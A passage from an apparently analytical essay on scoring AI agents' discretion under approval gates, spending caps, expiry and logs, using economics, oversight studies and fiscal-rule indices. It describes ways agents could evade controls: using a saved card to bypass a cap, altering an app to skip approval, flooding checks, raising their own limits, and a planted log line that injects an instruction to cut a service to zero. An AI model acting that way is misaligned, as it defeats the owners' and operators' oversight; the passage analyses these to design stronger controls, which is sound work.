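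Logging can partly replace an expiry if the person who reads the log can also stop the agent. If the agent can spend up to 50 euros an hour, a parent who checks the log every eight hours will find that at most 400 euros have been spent since the last check, the same limit as with an eight-hour expiry. But if the parent forgets to check, the agent keeps running, whereas an expiry would have stopped it.

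### Safety rules and liability

The choice between a gate and a log resembles one that economists have studied, between safety rules, which apply before anyone acts, and liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. A log can supply the evidence that liability depends on, but it does not itself make anyone liable.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modelled people whose activities can cause accidents. Each can spend money on care, which lowers the chance of an accident. The harm h that an accident would do differs from person to person, and a regulator who can't observe it has to set one standard of care, s, for everybody. The best such standard suits a person who poses the average risk, so it is too strict for some people and too lax for others. Liability lets people use what they know about their own risk, but it has weaknesses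 of its own. Victims sue only with probability q, and nobody can pay out more than their assets, y. A person who faces only liability therefore takes as much care as if the harm were

q × min(h, y)

When the standard and liability apply together, each person takes the larger of two amounts of care:

care = max{s, care under liability alone}

So each person's level of care depends on only one of the two controls. People who could do little harm take the care that the standard requires and would take less without it. Liability may lead people who could do a lot of harm to go beyond the standard, and they would act the same if the standard were removed. The cap and the expiry work the same way. Both controls are worth having because the population contains both kinds of people, and because liability deals with the more dangerous ones, the regulator can usually set a lower standard than it would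 without liability.

In Shavell's numerical example, harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The best standard, used alone, requires $86.12 of care. The table shows the effect of adding liability.

| Assets | Chance of a suit | Best standard alongside liability | People the standard affects | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 | Both |
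| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 | Both |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Everyone | Standard alone |

In the last row, even someone who could do $100,000 of harm takes care as if the harm were 0.5 × $60,000, or $30,000. Nobody takes more care than the standard requires, so adding liability to the standard has no effect.

An AI agent has no assets that a court could take, so y = 0 in this model. Holding the agent itself liable would produce no care, and only a prior rule would work. The people or companies who run agents do have assets, and the prospect of paying could lead them to supervise their agents better. The log can raise q, because one of the reasons Shavell gives for victims not suing is that harm can be hard to trace to its source, and a record of which agent ordered what, and when, makes it easier to trace. But if nobody reads the log, q doesn't change and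 the log adds nothing to the gate. The log's proper weight therefore depends on people around the agent, whom a checklist of constraints leaves out.

The uniform standard describes a budget cap or an expiry well, because somebody sets those in advance for every case, but it fits an approval gate poorly, because a parent can look at each order separately. Checking each order takes the parent's attention. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) counts administrative cost among four considerations that decide between rules and liability, along with who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay and whether anyone will sue. Administrative cost tends to favour control afterwards, since a family that opens the log only when something has gone wrong will spend less time than one that approves every order.

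Shavell's basic model also assumes that people know how much harm they could do, and agents often don't. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows one component of the harm and the parties can only estimate it. The standard alone is best if that component is much larger than the parties think, and liability alone is best if it is much smaller. The deleted photographs are an example of harm that is larger than the agent thinks. The agent may see only a folder that nobody has opened for two years, while the family knows there is no other copy. That is a good reason for a gate on deletions even if the agent is otherwise careful.

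### Do two controls strengthen each other?

In Shavell's model, someone who already takes more care than the standard requires will ignore it. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) describes a firm that would still take the standard into account. The firm pays for an accident only if a court later finds its precautions inadequate, and it doesn't know how much precaution the court will demand.

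A little more precaution saves this firm money by reducing the expected cost of accidents and by making the court less likely to find against it. If the firm is almost certain what level of precaution the court will require, the second saving is large near that level, and the firm takes more precaution than society would want. If the firm is very unsure of that level, a little more precaution hardly changes its chances in court, and the firm takes too little. A minimum standard raises precaution in both cases, so it helps when the firm would otherwise take too little and does harm when the firm would already take too much.

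Kolstad and colleagues assume that a firm that sees a minimum standard will stop expecting the court to accept anything less. The standard therefore affects even firms that already exceed it, because it makes the court's later judgment look stricter. The two constraints are complements, which would complicate a discretion score if agents behaved the same way. A parent who tells an agent "don't waste money" and judges the results later puts it in roughly the firm's position. If the parent then adds a 50-euro cap, the agent might infer that the family is careful with money and pass over a 30-euro purchase it would otherwise have made. The cap would then remove more freedom than its wording suggests. Experiments would be needed to find out whether agents do this.

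Kolstad and colleagues also assume that everyone always obeys the minimum standard, which is more realistic for a limit built into a payment token than for a written instruction.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, disputes both arguments for using the two controls together. He points out that in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a standard alone can always produce the best level of precaution, so liability is unnecessary. (An earlier comment by Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also supplied a mild premise that the argument had lacked.) Shavell's result depends on courts never correcting for victims who don't sue. If only half sue, courts could double the damages. Schmitz proves that if damages include this correction and everyone has the same wealth, one control is always enough. Liability is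 better if people can pay enough, and the standard is better if they can't.

Using both the standard and liability can help again when people's wealth varies, because the standard then constrains the poor and liability the rich. But if the regulator could set a different standard for each level of wealth, this reason for using both would disappear too, and each person would again face only one control.

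Schmitz's argument seems right, and it is a problem for a score that credits every constraint separately. The case for combining prior rules with liability applies mostly to mixed populations, whereas a net discretion score describes a single agent. But one agent makes many different decisions, and these can serve as the population. A gate could cover medicines and deletions while the log covers groceries. A scorer can express this with the coverage shares cⱼ, provided the two sets of decisions don't overlap. Where a gate and a log cover the same decision, one of them may well add nothing.

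Another argument for joint use carries over to agents quite well. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers harm that money can only partly compensate for, such as death or serious injury. Liability for negligence is then inefficient on its own, and the best policy may combine it with safety standards. Victims in this model can also change their own exposure to the risk, as the family could by keeping a second copy of its photographs.

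### Who reads the log

Political scientists later asked how Congress could control agencies that it seemed to spend little time watching. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight, police patrols and fire alarms. A lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare describes police patrols as centralised, active and costly, with examples such as reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. A fire alarm is an arrangement that lets citizens and interest groups monitor an agency on Congress's behalf.

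When a family spends an evening reading its shopping agent's log, that is police-patrol oversight. A delivery of the wrong shoes acts as a fire alarm without any monitoring, because whoever expected the right shoes will complain, and the family can then check the log to find out what happened. But if the agent has passed the family's address book to a marketing firm, nobody may ever complain, and the family won't learn of it from a log they don't read. Logging can come closest to replacing a gate where mistakes are visible to someone with a reason to object.

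Control beforehand and control afterwards also depend on each other. Hall and Miler (2008) argue that procedures reduce, but don't eliminate, legislators' need to intervene in agency decisions later, and that procedures sometimes need those interventions to work. An alarm, for example, is useful only if someone responds to it. Hall and Miler also cite Kathleen Bawn's 1997 work on a kind of substitution, in which legislators write more specific laws when they doubt that the agency will follow their wishes. A family that expects to be too busy to read logs next month has the same reason to write stricter rules now.

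Scholars have disagreed about how much later oversight is worth. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), some assume that agencies will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication, while others see how common oversight is and assume that it suffices. Someone who gives logging a weight of zero is making the first assumption about AI agents, and someone who gives it the same weight as a gate is making the second. There is some evidence that oversight changes behaviour. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill) matches oversight efforts to improper payments by US agencies and finds that hearings led to later declines in those payments, though it qualifies the size of the effect.

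Hearings constrain people who remember the last one and expect to attend another. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier tasks can't learn from a reprimand. The log can constrain it only indirectly, when somebody reads the entries and changes the agent's rules or replaces the model.

Gates, like logs, need human attention to work. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that either acts or asks at each step, while a human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. For illustration, if the agent asks at 90% of risky steps and the human independently oversees 50% of risky steps, 45% get reviewed. If the human never oversees, none do, however often the agent asks.

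Overman and Bayati deliberately let the agent decide when to ask, so the human in their model can't intervene when the agent chooses to act without asking. A gate in the payment system removes that weakness because the agent has to ask, but it still depends on a parent looking at the order before approving it.

### Four formulas

A scoring formula needs a single rule for combining constraints. Let eⱼ be the share of the agent's discretion that constraint j would remove on its own. Suppose an unconstrained agent would carry out 100 actions, of which a gate alone would stop 60 and a cap alone would stop 30. These two figures aren't enough to determine how many actions get through when the agent has both constraints.

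If the cap stops 30 actions that the gate would have allowed, 10 remain. If the 30 actions the cap stops are all among the 60 the gate stops, 40 remain. If the two are unrelated, the cap stops 30% of the 40 actions the gate allows, and 28 remain. Each result corresponds to a formula.

The *additive* formula assumes no overlap. In its simplest version

d = r(1 − Σ eⱼxⱼ)

where xⱼ is again 1 if the constraint is present and 0 if it isn't. One constraint can replace another at a fixed rate. With weights w₁ and w₂, losing one unit of the first takes w₁/w₂ units of the second to make up for it. If a gate has a weight of 3 and a log a weight of 1, a gate that covers 20% fewer decisions needs a log that covers 60% more. The rate is the same whether the gate gives up groceries or deletions.

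The *multiplicative* formula assumes that constraints are unrelated, so each removes a share of what the others left:

d = r × Π(1 − eⱼ), taken over the constraints present

The *weakest-link* formula assumes complete overlap. The constraint that leaves the least freedom sets the score, and the others have no effect:

d = r × min(1 − eⱼ), taken over the constraints present

One further formula contains the other three. Write sⱼ = 1 − eⱼxⱼ for the share of discretion that constraint j alone would leave, and let n be the number of constraints on the list. Then

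d = r × (Σ sⱼ^ρ − (n − 1))^(1/ρ)

with d = 0 if the expression in brackets is negative. An absent constraint has sⱼ = 1 and drops out. Setting ρ = 1 gives the additive formula. As ρ approaches 0 the result approaches the multiplicative formula, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the weakest link. This is a *constant-elasticity* form. Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ) for this formula. It is infinite in the additive case, 1 in the multiplicative case and 0 for the weakest link. (Statisticians use the same expression, under the name of the Clayton copula, to model events that tend to occur together.)

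The table applies the formulas to the same gate and cap, then adds an expiry that would remove 0.2 on its own and a log that would remove 0.1. The last two columns show the share of delegated authority that remains. All the figures are illustrative.

| Formula | ρ | Assumed overlap | Gate and cap | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | None | 0.10 | 0 |
| Multiplicative | close to 0 | As much as chance would produce | 0.28 | 0.20 |
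| Intermediate | −1 | More than chance | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Weakest link | minus infinity | Complete | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For the agent with a gate and a cap, the choice of formula changes the score by a factor of four, even with the same evidence about each constraint. Researchers could choose the weights carefully and still get a score that is far off because they added where they should have multiplied.

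No single ρ fits all six pairs. For spending, the cap and the expiry behave like a weakest link. A gate on deletions and a cap on spending hardly overlap, so adding them is reasonable. The multiplicative formula falls between those two extremes, so it is probably the best default when nobody knows how the constraints overlap.

None of the four can represent complements. An expiry that renews automatically and a log that nobody reads might each remove nothing. If a parent starts reading the log before each renewal, the two together could remove, say, 0.2, but every formula above would still give 0. An extra term can represent this:

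d = r(1 − e₁x₁ − e₂x₂ − e₁₂x₁x₂)

A positive e₁₂ means the two constraints do more together than the sum of what each does alone. The multiplicative formula is the special case in which e₁₂ = −e₁e₂, which can never be positive. With four constraints, there would be six such terms to estimate in addition to the four separate effects, which would take far more evidence than simply ranking the constraints.

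### The ceiling

The weighted version of Epstein and O'Halloran's index is also additive, and it has a further problem when the list of constraints is short. If the list has four constraints, an agent subject to all of them has f = 1, so d = 0 whatever the weights are.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent has four very mild constraints, each of which would remove 5% of its discretion: a gate for orders above a million euros, a cap of ten million, an expiry in five years and a log. The multiplicative formula leaves the agent with 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of its delegated authority. Subtracting the four effects directly leaves 80%, but the weighted additive score leaves it with no discretion.

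No statute in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample reached this ceiling, but an ordinary agent could easily have all four constraints on a list of four. Recording how many decisions each constraint covers helps if the gate covers only a few of them. But if all four constraints cover every decision, the score is still zero, however weak the constraints are.

One repair is to add a constant w₀ to the denominator, for the freedom that no constraint on the list can remove:

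f = Σ wⱼxⱼ / (w₀ + Σ wⱼ)

If w₀ and the four weights are all 1, an agent with every constraint keeps 20% of its authority. But the score of every heavily constrained agent then depends on w₀, and we can't work out what w₀ should be from knowing which constraints are stronger than others.

The multiplicative formula has no ceiling unless some constraint removes everything by itself, but it requires better evidence. The weighted additive score needs only relative weights, such as a gate counting three times as much as a log. Doubling every eⱼ changes the product, so a scorer who multiplies has to know *how much* freedom a gate removes, which is harder to learn from an expert or a technical document.

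### Failing together

Multiplying miss rates can also overstate the protection when constraints fail for the same reason. Suppose one parent both approves the agent's orders and reads its log in the evening. On four days out of five she catches every bad order. On the fifth she is too tired to look properly, approves everything and notices nothing in the log. Each control on its own misses 20% of bad orders. If the failures were independent, the two together would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But they fail on the same days, so together they still miss 20%, and reading the log adds no protection.

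Most cases will be less extreme. If φ is the correlation between the two failures, the share of bad orders that both controls miss is

0.04 + 0.16φ

A correlation of only 0.25 doubles the figure from 4% to 8%. The family could lower the correlation without adding a constraint by having the other parent read the log, or by having the same parent read it after a night's sleep. A checklist would record the same gate and the same log in each case.

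Software can also make constraints fail together. A single payment token may contain both the agent's budget cap and its expiry, so an agent that finds the family's card number saved in a browser can avoid both by using the card instead. A purchase that never reaches the payment record is left out of both the cap's running total and the log.

One constraint can also cause another to fail. A gate that sends a parent sixty requests a day may leave her too tired to read the log, so that adding the gate weakens the log. A lower budget cap could instead make the gate more effective, because an agent that can afford fewer orders sends fewer requests, and the parent has time to look at each one.

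A rough way to handle shared failures is to group the constraints that depend on the same person or component, count only the strongest in each group, and multiply the fractions of authority those constraints leave. In the illustrative example with all four constraints, the gate and the log depend on the same parent, and the cap and the expiry depend on the same token. The strongest in each group are the gate, which leaves 0.4, and the cap, which leaves 0.7, so the agent keeps 0.28 of its delegated authority instead of the 0.20 that multiplying all four would give.

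## Technical documents: weights from enforcement strength

Weighting by enforcement strength gives a constraint more weight the harder it is for an agent to act against it. The clearest precedent is an index of fiscal rules, which are standing numerical limits on a government's budget, such as a ceiling on debt or spending growth. Weise (2023), in *National Fiscal Frameworks during COVID-19*, counts some 60 national rules in the EU in 2011 and 113 in 2021. A simple count would give a minister's promise the same weight as an article of the constitution, so the European Commission also scores each rule's design.

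### The fiscal rule strength index

The index has five criteria. The table shows the scores the Commission used in 2017, as reproduced in Budimir (2017), *Debt Crisis in the EU Member States and Fiscal Rules*.

| Criterion | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal base | 0 for a political commitment | 3 for a rule in the constitution |
| Binding character | 0 if the government can change its targets at any time | 3 if nobody can change or suspend the rule outside well-defined situations |
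| Monitoring | 0 if nobody regularly reports on compliance | 3 for an independent authority, with extra points for early warnings and independent forecasts |
| Correction | 0 if the government has no duty to correct a breach | 4 if correction starts automatically, on terms and a timetable fixed in advance |
| Resilience to shocks | 0 if the rule has none of the four features listed on the right | 4, one each for an escape clause, a safety margin, targets adjusted for the economic cycle, and exclusions for costs outside the government's control |

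Weise names the same five criteria in 2023, though the points may have changed since 2017. An older version of the index scored media visibility and had no criterion for resilience.

The Commission rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and gives all five the same weight. Equal weighting therefore returns, but among criteria instead of rules, and a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. A rule that scores 1 on every criterion except correction, where it scores 0, gets 0.8 overall, even if a government that breaks it has no duty to put things right. Such averaging could be badly wrong for agents. If a payment provider enforces a spending cap perfectly but the agent can raise the cap, the cap barely constrains the agent, however good its other features are.

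The resilience criterion also treats escape clauses the wrong way for a discretion score. It gives a fiscal rule a point for having one, probably because a rule that can be relaxed in a crisis is more likely to last through it. EU governments triggered the escape clauses of 60 rules during the pandemic, according to Weise. Suspending a rule temporarily frees a government from it, just as a shopping agent that may skip the approval button in an emergency has more freedom than one that may not. An escape clause should therefore lower a constraint's weight.

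The Commission's method of combining rules is more useful. To score a country, the Commission multiplies each rule's strength by the share of public finances the rule covers, then adds up the results. Where several rules apply to the same part of government, the strongest counts in full, the second strongest counts for 1/2 and the third strongest for 1/3, because each extra rule adds less.

The illustrative gate and cap would remove 0.6 and 0.3 of an agent's discretion on their own. With this discount, they would together remove 0.6 + 0.15, which leaves 0.25. Plain addition leaves 0.10, and multiplication, which assumes the constraints are unrelated, leaves 0.28. The discount is only a rule of thumb, but in this example its result is close to that of multiplication.

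### Evidence from fiscal rules

The European Commission (2022) tested whether national fiscal rules help governments comply with the EU's own rules, using data on 28 countries from 1999 to 2019. Merely having national rules made no detectable difference, but the estimates were imprecise. The estimated effect on the structural balance (the budget balance after removing the effect of the economic cycle) was −0.3% of GDP with a standard error of 0.4, which is still consistent with a benefit of half a per cent of GDP.

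Governments that complied with their national rules also tended to comply with the EU's, and this link was usually stronger where the national rules scored higher on the strength index. For the structural balance, the link was twice as strong for national rules at the 80th percentile of the index as for rules at the 30th. The ratio was three for spending and one and a half for deficits. Debt rules showed the opposite pattern, which the Commission thinks may be a selection effect. It also warns against reading the results as cause and effect, since a government that cares about its budget may both write strong rules and obey them.

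These results support using strength as a multiplier, because in the Commission's regressions the effect of national compliance depends on strength. They don't show that a strong rule restrains a government regardless of what the rule limits.

A rule's strength score is also a poor guide to how often governments comply with it. Structural balance rules have the strongest design of the four types that the Commission compares, yet governments met them 48% of the time. They met spending rules, which have medium strength, 64% of the time, and deficit rules, the weakest type, 46% of the time. Strong design could still have helped, because a structural balance depends on estimates of the economic cycle and may be harder to hit.

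Other studies are consistent with a multiplier but don't prove it. Governments tend to spend more when revenue is unexpectedly high. A VoxEU chart from work by Belu Manescu and Bova (2020) shows that spending rules weaken this tendency, and that better-designed rules weaken it more. Lehtimäki and Kraemer (2026), in *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules*, coded rules only as present or absent and found mixed effects across 28 countries. Debt rules improved budget balances in the medium and long run, budget balance rules generally made no significant difference, and some rules were associated with worse balances. Coding strong and weak rules the same way could produce these mixed results, but so could differences in what the rules do.

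Because the index relies on written rules, researchers can apply it outside the EU. *Fiscal governance in the Western Balkans* (Jovanovic, Madzarevic-Sujster and colleagues, 2024) applied it to six economies and found weaker rules than in EU countries in the wider region. It also found only sporadic and limited signs that rules and fiscal councils had reduced deficits or kept debt sustainable.

### A ladder for AI agents

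An agent's constraints usually have no legal base to score, but each is enforced at a particular place, and an agent can reach some places more easily than others. The table ranks four places from weakest to strongest, using a weekly spending cap of 50 euros as the example. The strengths are illustrative.

| Where the limit applies | The 50-euro cap | How the agent could get past it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
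| Instruction in the prompt | The family's standing instructions mention it | Overlook it, or follow a web page that contradicts it | 0.25 |
| Check in the application | The shopping app adds up orders and refuses the one that goes over | Alter the app's files or settings | 0.5 |
| Check at a gateway | A separate program passes on every order, and the agent can't alter it | Find a route that avoids the gateway | 0.75 |
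| Limit held by an outside party | The payment provider declines the payment | Find another way to pay | 1 |

The order follows from an argument in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers. The paper assumes that an attacker can take full control of an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as a support ticket, so every important control must hold even if the agent is hostile. Instructions in the prompt fail this test, and the paper calls prompt-level defences "hygiene, not guarantees". A check inside the agent's own program is also suspect, because the design treats that program as untrusted too.

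One of Podala Narasimha's examples shows how the upper rungs work. An attacker who controls one program on the system writes a line in that program's log, telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by cutting the checkout service to zero copies. An agent with broad permissions might do it. In the proposed design, the agent's request first goes to a gateway, which refuses any request to cut a service to zero. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the request reaches the Kubernetes API server, which handles all changes to the system and applies the same rule.

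The API server is in the same position as the payment provider in the shopping example. An agent may get around a gateway, but it can't change the system without going through the server that makes the changes. Podala Narasimha notes that a rule enforced at the server holds even if the agent bypasses the gateway and contacts the server directly with a stolen credential.

A strong check must also test the right thing. An ordinary Kubernetes permission can allow or forbid an agent to change the number of copies of a service, but it can't allow every number except zero. The gateway can, because it examines the details of each request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a related distinction between access control, which governs the data a system may reach, and action control, which also governs what the system may do at the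 moment it acts. A bank can perfectly enforce a rule that only the family's agent may use the family's account and still let the agent buy anything.

### Coverage, failure and control of the settings

A constraint's place on the ladder is only a starting point. A gateway, for example, is strong only for the actions that pass through it. Podala Narasimha's agents have no network route to the API server, and their only route to the internet leads to the language model. A family's shopping agent with a web browser would rarely be this restricted. If only half of its purchasing decisions go through the gateway, a cap there has a coverage share cⱼ of 0.5, even if the cap works perfectly for that half.

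Coverage can be hard to judge from a document. Podala Narasimha's sample rule for the API server applies only to agents' accounts. In the full design, however, tool programs with their own accounts make the changes on the agents' behalf, so the description of that design applies the rule to both sets of accounts. A scorer who looked only at the sample might give the constraint full coverage, even though the sample rule would miss most of the changes.

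A scorer should also find out what happens when a check breaks. A check that *fails closed* refuses everything until somebody repairs it, while one that *fails open* lets everything through. Podala Narasimha's sample rule for the API server fails closed, and the sample policy for the gateway refuses any request that no rule permits. A check that fails open at random 1% of the time loses only about 1% of its strength. But if the agent can cause the failure, perhaps by flooding the check with requests, the check may provide very little protection against an agent that wants to get past it.

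Who may change the limit probably matters even more. Fiscal rules are weaker in this respect because a government may be able to change or suspend the rules that bind it. In Budimir's table, the UK's country score fell from 1.38 in 2008 to −0.96 in 2009, the lowest value in the table, then rose to 1.13 in 2010. Presumably the government had abandoned or suspended its rules during the financial crisis.

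An agent's operator can avoid this weakness by keeping the settings out of the agent's reach. In Podala Narasimha's design, a separate platform team controls the link between an agent's local account and its cloud permissions, so an agent that can edit its own part of the system still can't give itself more access. The family would make this mistake if anyone could raise the payment account's cap from the shopping app and the agent could operate that app.

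Since any one of these weaknesses can defeat a constraint, the lowest score summarizes its strength better than the average. Suppose a cap scores 1 for where it applies, 1 for failing closed and 0.25 for who can change it. The average is 0.75, the same as a sound gateway. The minimum is 0.25, the same as an instruction in the prompt, which is more accurate if the agent can raise the cap at any time. Coverage should be scored separately and multiplied by the minimum, because a constraint that covers half the decisions can still be very strong for that half.

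### How one design enforces the four constraints

Podala Narasimha's design contains a version of each of the four constraints. For an approval gate, the gateway holds the agent's request and shows a human reviewer the requester, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the changes. The approval covers only that request, and it expires. The gateway ties it to a hash, a short code computed from the tool and the details, which would differ if any detail changed. Under this gate, an agent approved to buy one pair of blue shoes in size 36 for 40 euros couldn't use that approval for a second pair or for the same shoes at 60 euros.

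Whether this gate applies depends on the action and the environment. Agents can read data anywhere without asking, and they can draft changes for a person to review. In a development environment, only deletions need approval. In the live system, agents need approval to make direct changes and can't delete anything, even with approval. This kind of ban is arguably a smaller grant of authority rather than a constraint, so it belongs in r.

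Budgets for each agent and each session limit the number of tool calls, the number of changes within a period, the amount of text the model processes and the money spent. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person if its repairs keep failing, the gateway keeps refusing its requests or a change doesn't help. This catches an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database.

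A limit on each session doesn't cap total spending unless something also limits the number of sessions. An agent limited to 20 euros per session can spend 200 euros a day if it can open ten sessions a day. A limit on each action doesn't cap the total either, since it allows any number of small actions. Both kinds of limit could be enforced as strongly as possible and still leave the family with a large bill. The total is limited only if the payment provider keeps a running sum across sessions.

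For expiry, Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived credentials that work only at their intended service, instead of permanent keys. For example, an agent that has gone wrong could use a 900-second credential for up to 15 minutes, but it could use a permanent key until somebody noticed and cancelled it. The design also includes a single prepared action that cancels the agent's credentials and closes its sessions at the gateway, which stops the agent from acting even if its program is still running.

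The gateway also logs every call, along with its decision on that call and a code linking the call to the original request and any approval. The API server keeps a separate record. The agent therefore can't leave an entry out, as it might if it wrote its own log.

### Illustrative weights

The shopping family has a less secure arrangement. Its app runs the agent, shows the approval button and writes the log, while a payment provider issues a token with a maximum amount and an expiry. On the ladder, the four constraints then have these weights:

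| Constraint | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | 0.5 | The app holds the order until a parent taps the button, so an agent that can alter the app can skip the wait |
| Budget cap | 1 | The provider declines any payment above the limit, whatever the agent or the app does |
| Expiry | 1 | The provider refuses the token after the deadline, and the agent can't change the provider's clock |
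| Logging | 0.5 | The app writes the log, so a change to the app could stop or alter the entries |

These weights apply to one arrangement, not to approval gates or budget caps in general. Podala Narasimha's gate would get 0.75 because the gateway enforces it. A gate would get 1 if the family's bank asked a parent to confirm every payment. A cap written only in the agent's instructions would get 0.25.

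If every agent in a comparison has its constraints in the same places, the weights can go directly into the formula for f. Otherwise, the formula hides the differences in enforcement strength that the scheme is supposed to measure. An agent with all four constraints in its prompt and an agent with all four held by outside parties would both get the maximum weighted additive score, f = 1, and so be scored as having no discretion.

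The solution is to divide by the number of constraints on the list, n, which is the same as dividing by the most they could score:

f = Σ sⱼcⱼ / n

Here sⱼ is the strength of constraint j and cⱼ is again its coverage. With full coverage, the agent with four instructions now has f = 0.25 and the agent with four outside limits has f = 1. If both have r = 0.8, their discretion scores are 0.6 and 0.

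### Strength and effect

The scheme's main advantage is that scorers can apply it before the agent has done anything. Design documents should show where a limit applies and who can change it, so two scorers who disagree can look it up. But the documents may not match the running system, or even each other. Podala Narasimha's table of permissions allows agents to make direct changes in a development environment without asking. As written, the sample gateway policy would refuse the most disruptive of these changes, because it permits them only in the live system after approval and refuses anything no rule permits. The samples are only illustrations, and this mismatch makes the agent less free. A policy that gave the agent more freedom than the table allows would be more dangerous, and Podala Narasimha lists inconsistent policies among the remaining risks. A scorer could quickly check the running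 system by sending it a forbidden request.

The numbers on the ladder are also not based on measurements. Podala Narasimha argues for the order of the controls but reports no attack success rates, so nobody knows whether a gateway is halfway between an application check and an outside limit. Drawing the weights at random while keeping their order would show how much a ranking of agents depends on the spacing.

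The right spacing also depends on the agent. Let q be the share of occasions on which an agent would follow a rule without any enforcement, and let h be the chance that the enforcement holds when the agent tries to break the rule. The rule then holds in a share of cases equal to

q + (1 − q)h

Nothing outside the agent enforces an instruction in the prompt, so h = 0 and the rule holds only as often as the agent follows it, in a share q of cases. An ideal outside limit has h = 1 and always holds. If an attacker controls the agent, q may be 0 and the instruction is worthless, as Podala Narasimha assumes. If the agent follows the rule 90% of the time, the instruction is worth 0.9, and moving the rule to a payment provider adds only 0.1. The ladder's value of 0.25 suits an agent that has earned little trust, but for a reliable agent it would greatly overstate the freedom that written instructions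 leave.

The most serious objection is that enforcement strength measures how hard a constraint is to evade, not how much discretion it removes. A log that no agent could avoid or alter would score 1, although it blocks nothing. A bank could perfectly enforce a ten-million-euro spending cap without affecting what a family's agent buys. In the illustrative weights, logging and the approval gate both have a weight of 0.5.

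A constraint's weight should be its enforcement strength multiplied by an estimate of its effect. Let eⱼ now be the share of discretion that constraint j would remove if the agent could not evade it. Its actual effect is then roughly sⱼeⱼ. The table uses the same four illustrative effects as the comparison of formulas.

| Constraint | Effect if the agent can't evade it | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
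| Approval gate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Budget cap | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Expiry | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Logging | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The cap has twice the enforcement strength of the gate but half the effect, so multiplying strength by effect gives them equal weight. Logging gets the least weight. Under the multiplicative formula, an agent with all four constraints keeps 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 37% of its delegated authority, compared with 20% if it could evade none of them.

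Multiplying can count the same weakness twice. If researchers measure the effect of an approval gate in a system where agents sometimes get around it, their estimate already includes the evasion, and multiplying by 0.5 would discount the gate again. Strength is then useful only for carrying the estimate over to a system that enforces the gate differently:

new effect = measured effect × new strength / old strength

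If a gate in an application (strength 0.5) removed 0.3 of an agent's discretion, the same gate at a payment provider (strength 1) should remove about 0.6.

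## Controlled experiments: weights from measured effect

The enforcement scheme multiplied each constraint's strength by its effect on the agent, but those effects, such as 0.6 for an approval gate, were assumptions. Researchers can replace them with measurements. They run an agent on a set of tasks without a constraint, run it again with the constraint, and compare how much it gets through. The effect of constraint j is then

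eⱼ = 1 − (amount with the constraint / amount without it)

If a rule cuts a shopping agent's orders from 50 a week to 40, its effect is 0.2. The researchers still have to decide what to count and what "without the rule" means, and both choices can change the result a lot.

### A budget cap measured in two ways

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, gave coding agents faulty programs to repair. In some conditions, a controller outside the agent ended any run that reached 1,532 tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes), enough for about two attempts. Every condition used the same 136 tasks, each run four times.

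| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, agent not told | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced, agent told | 57.9% | 609 |

The silent cap has an effect of 0.94 when measured in tokens but only 0.27 when measured in tasks solved in the same runs, because many of the tokens in the uncapped runs went on attempts that failed anyway. Tokens are probably closer to what a discretion score should measure, since an agent can be free to try something and still fail at it. The effect also depends on the size of the cap. On a smaller set of tasks, agents solved 63% with a cap of one attempt, 71% with two and 82% with four.

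The second row of the table is a rough test of the enforcement ladder. Agents that were told the budget but not held to it used six times that amount on average. Stating the budget cut token use by 8%, compared with 94% for the enforced cap, so its strength was less than 0.1, well below the 0.25 that the ladder assigns to an instruction in the prompt. This result may understate the strength of instructions in general, because the statement only mentioned a budget and didn't tell the agent to stay within it. Language models are also bad at predicting how many tokens they will use, so a token budget is harder to follow than an instruction like "Ask before you buy."

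The unrelated sentence, a placebo, told the agent only that the task was one of a batch of evaluations. Compared with saying nothing, telling agents about the enforced cap raised the share of solved tasks by 4.4 percentage points, while the placebo raised it by 7.2 points. The 4.4-point gain is therefore not evidence that knowing the budget helps. Measurements of a written rule's effect should compare the rule with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length rather than with no sentence.

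Agents that knew about the cap used about as many tokens as agents that read the placebo. This gives little sign that a cap makes an agent more cautious than the cap requires, an effect that the liability model of Kolstad and colleagues might suggest. Nabi and colleagues tested only short repair tasks and two open models, one of which solved almost nothing even without a cap.

### What "without" means

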